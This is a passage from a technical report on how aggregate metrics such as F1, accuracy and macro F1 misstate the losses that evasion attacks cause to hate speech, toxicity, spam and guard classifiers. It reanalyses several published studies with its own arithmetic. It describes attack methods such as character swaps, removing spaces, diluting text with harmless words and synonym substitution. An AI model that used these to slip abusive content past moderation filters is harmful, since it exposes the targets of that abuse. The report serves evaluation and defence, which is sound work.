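which is a net figure. The gross loss, L / TP, is larger whenever G is above zero.

A small experiment in *Evasion Attacks*, a paper presented in March 2026, includes one such message. Its spam filter, a version of DistilBERT, detected 66 of the 71 spam messages in a clean test set, missed 5 and raised 2 false alarms. The experimenters then applied a fixed series of mild changes to a few spam messages and recorded the spam probability after each step. For one message that the filter had missed, the probability rose from near 0 on the clean text to near 1 after some characters were swapped for others. None of the displayed messages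 went from detected to missed.

If that message were the only one in the test set whose classification changed, there would be 67 true positives and F1 would rise from 0.950 to 0.957, a detection loss of −1.5% (own arithmetic). The experimenters also tried a normalization step, which cleans up the text before the filter classifies it. With normalization, the probability for this message stayed near 0 throughout, so the filter missed it again.

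One message is weak evidence, but Salman and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale. One of their models, a version of BERT, caught 78.3% of a sample of unaltered spam. It caught more of the spam after each of the six attacks that made visible changes, from 80.4% when the attack swapped letters to 89.0% when it added stray letters. The paper gives the sample size as 300 messages, but its percentages are impossible with 300 and fit 392. If the sample was 392, the model caught 307 of the originals and 349 of the messages with stray letters. At least 42 of the 85 messages it had missed therefore became detectable, and the detection loss was −14% (own arithmetic).

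Salman and colleagues don't explain why this model improved. It may have learned from real spam that odd spelling is a sign of spam. The other six models they tested in the same way all did worse under every attack. The model that improved still lost 29% of its detections when the attack inserted invisible characters (own arithmetic).

An attack's net and gross losses can differ, and F1 does not show the difference. Suppose an attack on the running example hides 230 of the 400 detected comments but exposes 30 of the 100 that the classifier used to miss. The classifier now detects 200 comments, as it would if the attack had hidden 200 and exposed none, and F1 is 0.444 in both cases. A reader who has only that score and the clean counts can tell only that the gross loss is between 50% and 75%, since the attack can have exposed at most 100 comments. The range narrows as clean recall rises, because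 there are fewer missed texts for an attack to expose.

Because Gröndahl and colleagues also altered the texts that the classifiers already missed, the 49% and 54% calculated from their scores are net losses, and the attacks may have hidden more texts than that. The net figure is the relevant one for the people the comments target, because it determines how many hateful comments stay up. Someone whose comment the classifier already catches would care more about the gross figure. In the example, disguising that comment would get it through with a probability of 57.5%, although the classifier's net loss is 50%.

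## What accuracy and averaged F1 conceal

In the running example, an attack that hides half of the detected hateful comments lowers accuracy from 97.0% to 95.0%. A filter that never flagged anything would also be 95.0% accurate, because 95.0% of the comments are ordinary. Measured by accuracy, the attacked classifier is therefore no better than that filter, but a reader who sees only a drop of two percentage points could easily think the loss is minor (own arithmetic).

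Accuracy is an aggregate score, a single number that covers all classes. Papers on text classification also report several others:

- Micro-average F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and puts the sums into the F1 formula.
- Macro-average F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores of the classes.
- Weighted-average F1 is the mean of the same scores, but each class counts in proportion to its share of the test texts.
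- Balanced accuracy, or macro recall, is the plain mean of the recall of the classes.

The table shows how each score changes when an attack hides half (a = 0.5) or all (a = 1) of the 400 detected comments. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Score | Clean | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hateful class | 0.727 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.727 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.889 | 0.689 | 0.489 | 0.400 |
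| Macro F1 | 0.856 | 0.709 | 0.482 | 0.374 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.916 | 0.056 |
| Accuracy and micro F1 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.040 |
| F1, ordinary class | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.964 | 0.020 |

### Accuracy and micro F1

A one-class attack turns a × TP correct decisions into errors and changes nothing else. With N texts in the test set, accuracy therefore falls by a × TP / N. Since TP is recall times the number of hateful texts, this comes to

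fall in accuracy = a × recall × prevalence,

where recall is the clean value. For a = 0.5 that is 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.02. Neither a nor recall can exceed 1, so no attack on a class that makes up 5% of the texts can lower accuracy by more than five points.

Micro F1 equals accuracy when each text has exactly one label and receives exactly one prediction. Every error then counts twice, since a missed hateful comment is a false negative for the hateful class and a false positive for the ordinary class. With C correct decisions and E errors, micro F1 is 2C / (2C + E + E), which reduces to C / (C + E), the accuracy. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves this for any number of classes. The two scores can differ for classifiers that assign several labels to a text.

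A reader who knows the clean recall and the prevalence can recover the detection loss, a, by dividing the fall in accuracy by both. But the fall in accuracy is so much smaller than the detection loss that rounding makes the result unreliable. If a paper reports accuracy as 97% before the attack and 95% after, the true fall lies between one and three points, and the detection loss could be anything from 25% to 75% (own arithmetic).

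The compression is as strong on real data. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces from hateful tweets, the hate-class F1 of one CNN+GRU model fell from 0.43 to 0.00. About 6% of the tweets in the dataset were hateful, and the model had already missed many of those before the attack, so its accuracy would have fallen by only about two points (calculated here from the hate-class and macro F1 before the attack).

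### Balanced accuracy, weighted F1 and macro F1

With two classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of the hateful class's recall and the ordinary class's recall, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The attack doesn't change the false-positive rate, so balanced accuracy falls by half the loss in recall, or a × recall / 2, whatever the prevalence. Opitz tested the common metrics for five properties that researchers seem to expect of a "macro" score, and macro recall has all five. Two of them are that the score stays the same when a class becomes more or less common and that guessing has a known baseline, which is 0.5 for two classes. The 0.489 in the table is close to that baseline, so it is easy to recognize as the score of a classifier that can no longer tell the classes apart.

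The two averaged F1 scores also depend on the F1 of the ordinary class, which is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). The attack alters no ordinary comments, but it lowers this F1 because each newly missed hateful comment counts as a false positive for the ordinary class and reduces that class's precision. With 9,300 true negatives, the 400 additional errors lower this F1 by only 0.020.

The fall in macro F1 is the sum of half of each class's fall, 0.364 from the hateful class and 0.010 from the ordinary class. When the attacked class is rare, doubling the fall in macro F1 usually gives a slight overestimate of the fall in the attacked class's F1.

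Weighted F1 multiplies the attacked class's large fall by 0.05 and the other class's small fall by 0.95, which gives 0.036 and 0.019. It falls slightly more than accuracy, but about a third of its fall comes from the unattacked class (own arithmetic). Opitz compares weighted F1 with accuracy and found no clear reason to prefer it. He also shows that an additional error can sometimes raise it. That can't happen in a one-class attack, because the rise requires the class shares to change, and the attack alters texts without adding or removing any.

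A single number for the whole confusion matrix can be more sensitive than this. Some papers on imbalanced data use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between predictions and true labels and is 0 for guessing. In the running example, it falls from 0.715 to 0.421 and then to −0.033 (own arithmetic), closely following the F1 of the hateful class.

### The lowest possible macro F1

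When the attack hides everything, the F1 of the hateful class is 0 and macro F1 is half the F1 of the ordinary class. Let t be the share of all test texts that are ordinary and correctly classified. With no true positives left, every other text is an error, so the F1 of the ordinary class is 2t / (1 + t) and

lowest macro F1 = t / (1 + t).

In the running example, t is 0.93 and the floor is 0.93 / 1.93 = 0.482. A classifier that has stopped detecting the attacked class therefore still has a macro F1 of 0.48, which may look like the score of one that half works. If half of the comments were hateful and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the floor would be 0.33 (own arithmetic).

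The floor also helps to check whether a published score is labelled correctly. In a final experiment, Gröndahl and colleagues combined two kinds of attack, removing the spaces from each hateful text and adding one harmless word. The results table, captioned "F1-scores (macro)", lists a score under attack of 0.00 for four of the seven models and 0.01 for a fifth.

None of these five can be a macro-average, because the attack changed only hateful texts and each model classified the ordinary ones as before. The LSTM, for example, had a clean hate-class F1 of 0.70 and a clean macro F1 of 0.78, so its F1 on ordinary tweets must have been about 0.86. These class scores imply 1.17 true positives and 3.07 true negatives for every error. True negatives therefore make up a share t of 3.07 / (1.17 + 3.07 + 1), or 0.59, of all tweets, which puts the floor for macro F1 at about 0.37. For its macro F1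 to round to 0.00, the LSTM would have had to get fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary tweets right (own arithmetic).

The clean scores in the same table also suggest that the caption is wrong. Three of them equal the hate-class scores in the study's main results, which are 0.75 for both character models and 0.50 for the word-level logistic regression. The true macro F1 of both character models is 0.86. The other four clean scores match neither the hate-class nor the macro figures elsewhere in the paper, so they don't show which F1 the table reports.

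*Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2018), a master's thesis by one of the study's authors, prints the same seven attacked scores, but its caption describes them as F1 on the "hate" class. All seven clean scores in the thesis table also match the hate-class scores in the main results.

The wrong caption does the most harm when the scores look plausible. The character-level logistic regression scored 0.52 under the combined attack, which is above the floor for a macro-average, so it could pass for one. As a hate-class F1, down from 0.75, this score means the model lost 41% of its detections. Misread as a macro F1, down from 0.86, it would mean a loss of about 90% (own arithmetic).

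### Averages over attacked images

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually alter test images of every class and report the average accuracy, which hides which classes suffered most. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that this average might give a "false sense of robustness". They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of equal size. One of their models, trained to resist attacks, classified 48.8% of the altered images correctly, but its accuracy on cats, its weakest class, was more than 30 points lower.

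Rarity can't explain this, since there are as many cats as ships or trucks. Benz and colleagues attribute it at least partly to the resemblance between classes such as cats and dogs. Balanced accuracy wouldn't help either, because it equals accuracy when classes are the same size. Even if a model misclassified every cat, its average accuracy would fall by at most ten points (own arithmetic).

Training against attacks made accuracy more unequal across classes. On unaltered images, the weakest class was about 9 points below the average for an ordinary model and about 30 points below it for the attack-resistant one. Benz and colleagues then retrained the resistant model with more weight on its weak classes. Under attack, accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but average accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. Someone who looked only at the average would have rejected this change, even though it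 helped the weakest class.

More recently, *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) found similar differences between classes without attacking the models. For each image, the method calculates a lower bound on how large a change must be to alter the model's decision, then averages the bounds within each class. The resulting score runs from 0 to about 1.25. Of the 17 CIFAR-10 models tested, all trained by other researchers to withstand attacks, 13 were weakest on cats and four on dogs.

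The gap between a model's best and worst class ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues' error bound is 0.069 for each class score and twice that for the gap, so chance could explain the smallest gaps but not the largest. They also scored five models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Two of the models had a class that scored 0.000, although their averages were 0.36 and 0.28.

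Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher average scores have larger gaps between classes, and they see a conflict between robustness and fairness. The absolute gaps are larger, but inequality relative to the mean, which their tables report as a Gini coefficient, is lower. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest averages have the five lowest Gini coefficients and the five highest scores for their weakest class (own comparison). Choosing among these models by the average would therefore have worked fairly well for cats too, but the average conceals how much weaker the worst class is than the rest.

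In an attack on one class of a text classifier, the researcher knows from the start which class will suffer, but the published score may not give that class enough weight to show the damage.

### What aggregate scores are good for

A score for one class can improve while the rest of the classifier gets worse. Benz and colleagues showed this by training an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with increasing weight on cats. At the highest weight, it recognized 97.0% of cats, up from 83.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%.

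An attack on a fixed classifier can't cause damage of this kind, but a defence can. The bad defence in the earlier example, a retrained model, catches every hateful comment but flags half of the ordinary ones. Its accuracy is 52.5%, compared with 95.5% for the undefended model when an attack has hidden 150 comments. Balanced accuracy showed the attack well but doesn't reveal the harm from this defence, since it rises slightly from 0.739 to 0.750 (own arithmetic). The F1 of the hateful class also exposes this defence, but when there are more than two classes, it doesn't reflect confusion among the others, which an aggregate score can.

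Aggregate scores also allow comparison with other work. Much of the field compares systems in shared tasks, competitions where many teams use the same data. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from five years of SemEval, a large annual series of these competitions, and found that macro F1 was the most common metric. If a study of attacks reports its classifier's macro F1 on unattacked data, readers can see whether the classifier was competitive or weak.

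Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of metric, and organizers seldom defend theirs. Opitz found that almost three-quarters of the papers gave no argument for their metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". He also re-ranked 37 systems from a competition on the sentiment of tweets, which the organizers had judged by macro recall, and found that the fifth-place system had the highest accuracy. He advises publishing more than one number and, when there are only a few classes, considering giving the recall of each. For a study of one-class attacks, this would add one column and let readers calculate the number of newly missed texts directly.

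### Two scores with the same name

Macro F1 is also hard to compare across papers because researchers use the name for two different calculations. One is the mean of the per-class F1 scores, as defined above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview, describes only the second. Fewer than a quarter of the papers in Opitz's survey printed a formula, so it can be hard to tell which calculation the organizers used. He quotes one team that had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organizers used the second.

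*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores, and can be higher by as much as 0.5. In one example, a classifier gets only 200 of 10,200 items right, and all its errors assign items of one class to the other. The mean of its F1 scores is 0.02, while the other formula gives 0.505. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. The paper recommends the mean of the F1 scores because the other formula scores heavily biased classifiers too highly.

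A one-class attack pushes errors in one direction, so the choice of formula can affect how much damage is measured. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 500 hateful and 500 ordinary comments, and an attack then makes it label 90% of the hateful ones as ordinary. Macro F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.44 by the recommended formula but only to 0.64 by the other. In the running example the two results always differ by less than 0.01, because the 200 false alarms partly offset the misses (own arithmetic).

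If the attack hides every detected text in a two-class test, both formulas for macro F1 give half the F1 of the ordinary class. That is the lowest macro score the attack can produce under either formula, so the zeros in the 2018 table cannot be macro scores.

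## Which texts are perturbed, and what happens to false positives

A reader can calculate the number of lost detections from a fall in F1 only if the attack doesn't change the number of false positives, which depends on which texts the researcher altered. Some researchers alter only texts of the attacked class. Others alter every text in the test set in the same way, or attack both classes and try to make the classifier mistake each for the other. Some test sets contain only texts of the attacked class.

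The table applies all four designs to the running example. In each one the attack hides 200 of the 400 detected hateful comments, so 300 go undetected and recall is 0.40. For the second row, suppose that the changes also remove half of the 200 false alarms. For the third, suppose that the attack gets 10% of the 9,300 correctly passed comments flagged. (All figures are own arithmetic.)

| Texts altered | False alarms after the attack | Clean F1 | Attacked F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
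|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments only | 200 | 0.727 | 0.444 | 0.095 |
| All comments, in the same way | 100 | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| Both classes, each towards the other | 1,130 | 0.727 | 0.219 | 0.095 |
| Hateful comments, with no others in the test | 0 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 1.000 |

In the first row, F1 falls only because the classifier misses more hateful comments. When the researcher alters all comments, F1 measures how well the classifier would work if everybody wrote this way, and a change that removes false alarms makes the attack look milder. When she attacks both classes, F1 combines hateful comments that get through with ordinary comments that get blocked, and a reader needs another figure to separate them. In the last row, F1 again falls only because of missed hateful comments, since there are no false alarms, so F1 is recall on a different scale.

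### Tests without ordinary texts

Without ordinary texts in the test, precision is 1 as long as the classifier detects anything, and F1 is 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. Solving for recall gives the formula for F∗, R = F / (2 − F). The attacked F1 of 0.571 in the table therefore means a recall of 0.40. F1 is higher than recall except at 0 and 1, so it makes the classifier seem to catch a larger share of texts than it does.

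A program that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on such a test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, gives the F1 of a program that always answers "unsafe" as 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe items. If every item is unsafe, π is 1 and so is the F1. On one benchmark, where 52.7% of the items are unsafe, the program would score 0.690. Five real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although they did distinguish safe from unsafe items to some extent. The model with the fewest false alarms scored 0.702, only slightly higher than the program.

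Tests of guard models, which screen what people ask chatbots, sometimes have this design. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) describes two of its six collections, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, as consisting of harmful requests. It averages F1 over all six, so false positives can lower only four of the scores in that average.

*Exstill* (2026), a company's comparison of its own two guard models with four others, shows that a guard can have a perfect F1 on one test set and still flag many harmless prompts. Two of the others, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, have an F1 of 100.0 on HarmBench. Both are among the three guards that flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest HarmBench F1 of the six, 97.6, but flagged only 6.8% of the harmless prompts. If the HarmBench test contains only harmful requests, an F1 of 97.6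 corresponds to a recall of 95.3% (own arithmetic).

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), another comparison of guard models, reports recall for attack-only collections because they have no harmless class. This loses no information, and nobody will mistake the result for a score that accounts for false alarms.

The same paper shows how few extra false positives it takes to move F1 when the test includes harmless texts. On 945 chatbot replies, 6.5% of them harmful, one of two test programs recorded 15 more false positives and one more miss than the other, and its precision was 0.568 instead of 0.689. The counts that fit these figures are 50 and 51 detections out of 61 harmful replies, which give F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.76. A reader who attributed this difference to an attack on the harmful replies alone would calculate a 17% loss of detections, although the actual loss was one in 51 (own arithmetic).

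### Noise on every comment

Kurita and colleagues tested five toxicity classifiers in a study that first appeared in 2019. They assumed an attacker who can't query the classifier and relies on public data. They used a large collection of labelled comments to list the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. The attack disguised these words by changing characters, and diluted each comment by repeating some of its harmless words.

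They ran it on 64,000 Wikipedia comments, from a dataset in which 9.5% are toxic, and set each classifier's threshold to give the best F1 on the training data. Three of the five classifiers are neural networks. One uses BERT, and the others use fastText and ELMo, which turn words into numbers that a network can process. The fourth is a logistic regression, included as a simple baseline. They designed the fifth, CDAE, to reconstruct disguised words from their letters and context.

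In the table, the recall and F1 columns come from the study and the last two columns are own arithmetic.

| Classifier | Recall, clean to attacked | Toxic-class F1, clean to attacked | False alarms per 100 toxic comments | Attacked F1 if false alarms had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 to 0.344 | 0.652 to 0.459 | 70 to 15 | 0.34 |
| fastText | 0.902 to 0.485 | 0.674 to 0.546 | 77 to 29 | 0.43 |
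| ELMo | 0.887 to 0.569 | 0.654 to 0.538 | 83 to 55 | 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.914 to 0.604 | 0.685 to 0.596 | 75 to 42 | 0.51 |
| CDAE | 0.894 to 0.597 | 0.677 to 0.597 | 75 to 40 | 0.51 |

The logistic regression lost 58% of its recall but only 30% of its F1. F1 always falls by less than recall in a one-class attack, but this gap is larger than such an attack would produce. Applying the formula for one-class attacks to the two F1 scores gives a recall loss of 38%, well below the actual 58% (own arithmetic).

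Precision shows what went wrong. Anyone who has F1 and recall can recover it:

precision = FR / (2R − F).

For the logistic regression, precision rises from 0.54 before the attack to 0.69 after it (own arithmetic). If the attack had altered only toxic comments, precision would have fallen to 0.33. The noise must therefore have altered non-toxic comments too, removing some false positives.

The paper's appendix confirms this with examples of perturbed text that include a polite note about corrected figures on a Wikipedia page, now with several misspellings and a repeated phrase. The attack used a list of 50,000 "toxic" words, so it was bound to alter many harmless ones. False alarms probably fell because ordinary comments that a classifier wrongly flags tend to contain words typical of abuse, and the attack disguised those too.

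Precision can miss the problem. For the ELMo classifier it hardly changed, going from 0.52 to 0.51, because the classifier lost about a third of its false alarms along with about a third of its detections. A more reliable check is the number of false positives per text of the attacked class, which comes from the same two scores:

FP / (TP + FN) = 2R/F − R − 1.

A one-class attack on a fixed classifier cannot change this number, apart from rounding. But it fell for all five classifiers on the Wikipedia comments. On a second test set, of 860 tweets, it fell for four of the five (own arithmetic).

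Kurita and colleagues' own remark about attackers' motives suggests leaving the ordinary comments unperturbed. If they had done so, the F1 of the logistic regression would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.459, a fall of 48% instead of 30% (own arithmetic). Their headline result is still sound because they state it as recall, which depends only on toxic comments.

The choice of design also affects which classifier looks best. BERT was more robust to added words and CDAE to changed characters, so Kurita and colleagues combined the two by averaging their predicted probabilities. Under attack, this ensemble had a recall of 0.725, compared with 0.604 for BERT alone (another table in the paper gives BERT 0.597), but its F1 was slightly lower, at 0.590 compared with 0.596. By my calculation, for every 100 toxic comments, the ensemble caught 12 more than BERT and raised 31 more false alarms.

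Those false alarms came from ordinary comments with noise added. The paper gives no scores for the ensemble on unaltered text. If the ensemble raised about 75 false alarms per 100 toxic comments on that text, as BERT and CDAE each did, a test that altered only the toxic comments would have given it an F1 of about 0.59, against 0.51 for BERT (own arithmetic). The F1 scores in the paper therefore do not show an advantage that the ensemble may well have had against real attackers.

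### Attacks in both directions

Many general-purpose attack programs look for any change that makes a classifier wrong, whatever the true class of the text. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, a benchmark for misinformation detectors, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes any prediction, while a targeted attack starts only from misinformation that the classifier has correctly detected. They point out that an untargeted success need not help a malicious user. About two-thirds of the texts in their rumour dataset are credible, so an untargeted attack on it has more opportunities to get a credible text flagged than to get a rumour through (own arithmetic).

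The imbalance is much greater in the toxicity study by Furniturewala and Zubiaga. They attacked 7,400 Wikipedia comments, 583 toxic and 6,817 non-toxic, by substituting words. The attack succeeded against RoBERTa on 2,415 of them. Even if those include every toxic comment, at least 1,832 successes, or 76%, were non-toxic comments that the classifier then labelled toxic (own arithmetic), which is not a result that someone trying to post abuse would want.

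The composition of this set matters because the study's main finding depends on it. RoBERTa contains 144 attention heads, components that relate the words of a text to one another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga disabled them one at a time and found that disabling a single head raised accuracy on the successful attacks by 70.4 percentage points from almost zero. They present this as a defence that needs no retraining and lowers accuracy on unaltered text by at most 0.6 points.

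A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would do better on this measure without detecting any abuse. It would get at least 76% of the same texts right, and 92% of the unaltered comments (own arithmetic). A gain of 70.4 points therefore doesn't show that the classifier again detects the toxic comments it had started to miss.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also ran a test that makes it possible to find out. They varied the share of toxic comments in the test set and measured what disabling the two most vulnerable heads did to RoBERTa at each step:

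| Toxic share of the test set | Accuracy gained on attacked comments (points) | Accuracy lost on unaltered comments (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 67.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 70% | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

Both columns lie almost exactly on straight lines, as they should if the effect on each class is constant and only the mix changes. Extending the lines to 0% and 100%, which is this report's own extrapolation, gives an estimate for each class. By these estimates, disabling the heads corrected about 97% of the attacked non-toxic comments and almost none of the attacked toxic ones. On unaltered text, it lowered the recall of toxic comments by about 41 points and slightly improved accuracy on non-toxic ones. The estimates therefore indicate that the modified classifier simply predicts "non-toxic" much more often.

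The study reports that RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered comments was 79.9% on a balanced set and 94.5% on the natural mix. Together these figures imply that it originally caught about 63% of toxic comments. With the two heads disabled, it would catch little more than 20%, and its toxic-class F1 on the natural mix would fall from about 0.64 to roughly 0.35. Reported accuracy on that mix fell by only 0.6 points because so few of the comments are toxic. The detection rates and F1 scores are this report's own calculations.

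Furniturewala and Zubiaga draw a related conclusion from the same figures. They describe the disabled heads as "selective toxic-class detectors" and use the variation in the loss to explain why it looked small on the natural mix. That reading is convincing, but it undermines the claim that switching these heads off is a defence, at least if the aim is to catch disguised abuse. For BERT on the same comments, the lines give a similar result, with about 74% of the attacked non-toxic comments corrected and again almost none of the toxic ones (own extrapolation).

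The result doesn't hold in all of the study's experiments. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, RoBERTa's gain rose with the share of toxic statements, from 27.3 points at 10% to 38.4 at 90%. Disabling two heads seems to have restored the correct classification of about 40% of the attacked toxic statements (my extrapolation). The study would be easier to interpret if it had reported recovery separately for each class throughout.

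### Defences that flag too much

The opposite kind of defence makes a classifier flag more. Suppose an attack on the running example has hidden half of the 400 detected comments by misspelling them, which leaves an F1 of 0.444. The operator adds a rule that flags any comment with odd spelling, and all 400 detections come back. But people also misspell words by accident or write in slang. If the rule catches 10% of the 9,300 ordinary comments that the classifier used to pass, it adds 930 false alarms to the existing 200, and F1 is

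800 / (800 + 1,130 + 100) = 0.394,

which is lower than without the defence. The rule improves F1 only if it flags fewer than 700 additional ordinary comments, or 7.5% of those 9,300 (own arithmetic).

If the test set had contained no ordinary comments with odd spelling, the rule would have added no false alarms and F1 would have returned to 0.727. The defence would have seemed to undo the attack with no side effects. A test set can easily end up like this, because researchers have good reasons to clean their data. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019), for example, kept 2,767 of 2,969 comments for its toxicity experiment. One condition was that the most toxic word in the comment appear at least 100 times in the data, since rare words are often misspellings. This filtering makes it easier to measure the effect of added misspellings, but it also removes some of the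 comments that a rule against odd spelling would wrongly flag.

Altering every ordinary comment would exaggerate the false positives, because in practice some ordinary comments are spelled correctly. In the running example, the rule would flag all 9,500 of them and F1 would be 0.08 (own arithmetic). A fairer test leaves the ordinary comments as written and makes sure they include the usual share of odd spelling.

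Kurita and colleagues' results for adversarial training show the same trade-off in a real defence. They retrained BERT on comments with the same kinds of noise as the attack. Its recall under attack rose from 0.604 to 0.765, but its F1 rose only from 0.596 to 0.614, because false alarms increased from 42 to 73 per 100 toxic comments (own arithmetic). When the attack and the training noise were both limited to character changes, the defence appeared to help by recall, which rose from 0.608 to 0.697, but not by F1, which fell from 0.600 to 0.588.

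Most of these additional false alarms are on ordinary comments that were disguised only for the test. For ordinary users, the results on unaltered text matter more. On that text, the retrained BERT had a recall of 0.904 instead of 0.914 and an F1 of 0.653 instead of 0.685, or 86 false alarms per 100 toxic comments instead of 75. If these false-alarm rates are combined with recall under attack, as in a test that alters only toxic comments, the defence raises F1 from 0.51 to 0.58 (own arithmetic). The defence makes the classifier somewhat worse on unaltered text, but it helps considerably more against an attacker who alters only toxic comments than the published rise of 0.018 suggests.

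### A two-sided test from 2021

In 2021, Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues proposed in *AAA* that abuse detectors be tested on difficult texts of both classes. They criticized the 2018 attacks on hate speech classifiers because adding 10 to 50 words to a short tweet produces text that hardly anyone would write. They also argued that the attacks can't show whether a classifier understands what has changed, since none of them changes the correct label.

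Their own test had four parts. The correct answer was "abusive" for abusive posts with a few hashtags typical of harmless posts, and for harmless posts with an abusive one in front. It was "not abusive" for harmless posts with hashtags typical of abusive ones, and for posts that quote an abusive one without agreeing with it, usually to object.

Each part contains texts of only one class, so Calabrese and colleagues used the share of correct predictions instead of F1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four shares, which is the fourth root of their product. A program that flags everything gets 100% on two parts and 0% on the other two, so its overall score is 0%. Random guessing scores 50%.

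They tested three classifiers on a collection of tweets, about 32% of them racist or sexist. The classifiers were a simple word-based model, an ordinary BERT model, and a BERT model trained to rely less on words such as "gay" or "black". The last column shows the F1 of the abusive class in a one-class test, calculated here from their figures.

| Classifier | Abusive posts with harmless hashtags | Harmless posts with abusive hashtags | Quoted abuse | Overall score | F1, only abusive posts altered |
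|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based model | 33.3% | 59.5% | 51.9% | 46.5% | 0.46 |
| BERT | 51.3% | 60.3% | 35.2% | 50.9% | 0.61 |
| BERT, less reliant on group names | 73.6% | 40.0% | 19.6% | 45.5% | 0.69 |

The third classifier would have ranked first by a clear margin in a one-class test with the harmless hashtags. It came last in the two-sided test because it flagged 60% of the harmless posts with added hashtags and 80% of the harmless posts that only quoted abuse. It already raised more false alarms than the others on unaltered posts. The F1 in the last column includes those false alarms, but not the additional ones on the harder posts.

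Calabrese and colleagues counted both hate speech and offensive language in the Davidson tweets as abusive. On this dataset, the same classifier caught 97.9% of abusive tweets with harmless hashtags, but correctly labelled only 1.2% of tweets that quoted abuse as non-abusive.

The overall score also has weaknesses. The word-based model did best on quoted abuse partly because it often failed to recognize the abuse in the first place, so two errors cancelled out. The test also doesn't simulate an attacker, since people who object to abuse aren't trying to get their posts removed. Calabrese and colleagues intended the test to complement F1 on standard data and recommended publishing all four shares. For a study of one-class attacks, the two shares for non-abusive posts are the more useful addition, because perturbing only abusive posts doesn't show how the classifier treats non-abusive ones.

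## When a changed prediction counts as a miss

The calculations so far count a new miss whenever the classifier stops flagging a hateful text. This assumes that the text is still hateful after the attacker has changed it, and that moderators leave up texts in its new class. But a program that swaps words until the prediction changes may replace the insult, and a classifier with more than two classes may move a hateful text into another class of texts that moderators remove.

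### Texts that stop being hateful

Suppose an attack on the running example gets 200 of the 400 detected comments past the classifier, but 50 of those 200 no longer express any hate. The classifier is right to pass those 50. They are now true negatives, the hateful class has shrunk to 450 comments, and F1 is

400 / (400 + 200 + 250) = 0.471

instead of 0.444 (own arithmetic).

One could also count the 50 as failed attacks, because the insults didn't get through and the classifier would still catch the original wording. The attack then hid only 150 comments, and F1 is 0.526. This higher figure describes how much of the intended hate got past the classifier, while the lower one describes how well the classifier handles the altered texts as they stand. The conversion from F1 to detection loss works only with 0.526, because it assumes that the hateful class keeps its size.

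Researchers who check only the texts that got past the classifier may adjust F1 in the wrong direction. If the attack also removed the hate from 50 of the 200 comments that the classifier still flags, those 50 are false alarms. F1 is then 300 / 800, or 0.375, which is below the uncorrected 0.444 (own arithmetic).

### An early attempt at a definition

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers had no shared definition of a successful attack on text. It proposed that an attack succeeds only if it fools the model and meets the constraints that suit the situation. These may concern meaning, grammar, the amount of text changed, and whether a reader would suspect tampering.

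They then tested two attacks that replace words with synonyms, mostly on film and business reviews. Human judges rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues had proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum, but the attacks scored 3.28 and 2.70. In one case, a "riveting" film with a "romantic ride" became a "baffling" one with a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new label. *Elephant in the Room*, another evaluation from 2020, likewise reports that most attacks fooled the classifiers but often failed to preserve the original label.

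Morris and colleagues tightened one of the attacks by requiring much closer synonyms, more similar sentences and no new grammatical errors. The ratings rose to about 4, but the success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The synonym rule caused most of that fall. Removing the grammar check raised success rates by less than two points.

These results don't carry over directly to hate speech. Strict similarity limits also reject many edits that would not have changed the correct label, so the low success rates partly reflect the limits. Morris and colleagues note that readers sometimes collude with the person who altered a document and don't mind signs of tampering. The audience for a disguised insult is often in that position, so bad grammar alone doesn't make an altered insult invalid. For F1, the text only has to still belong to the class.

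### Checking altered hate speech by hand

*HateBench* started from 120 hateful texts in its attacks on Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate, an open-source detector. Three annotators checked altered versions of 30 texts for each of five attacks on each detector, 450 in all. They counted an altered text as equivalently hateful if it was still hateful and targeted the same identity group. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.788, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

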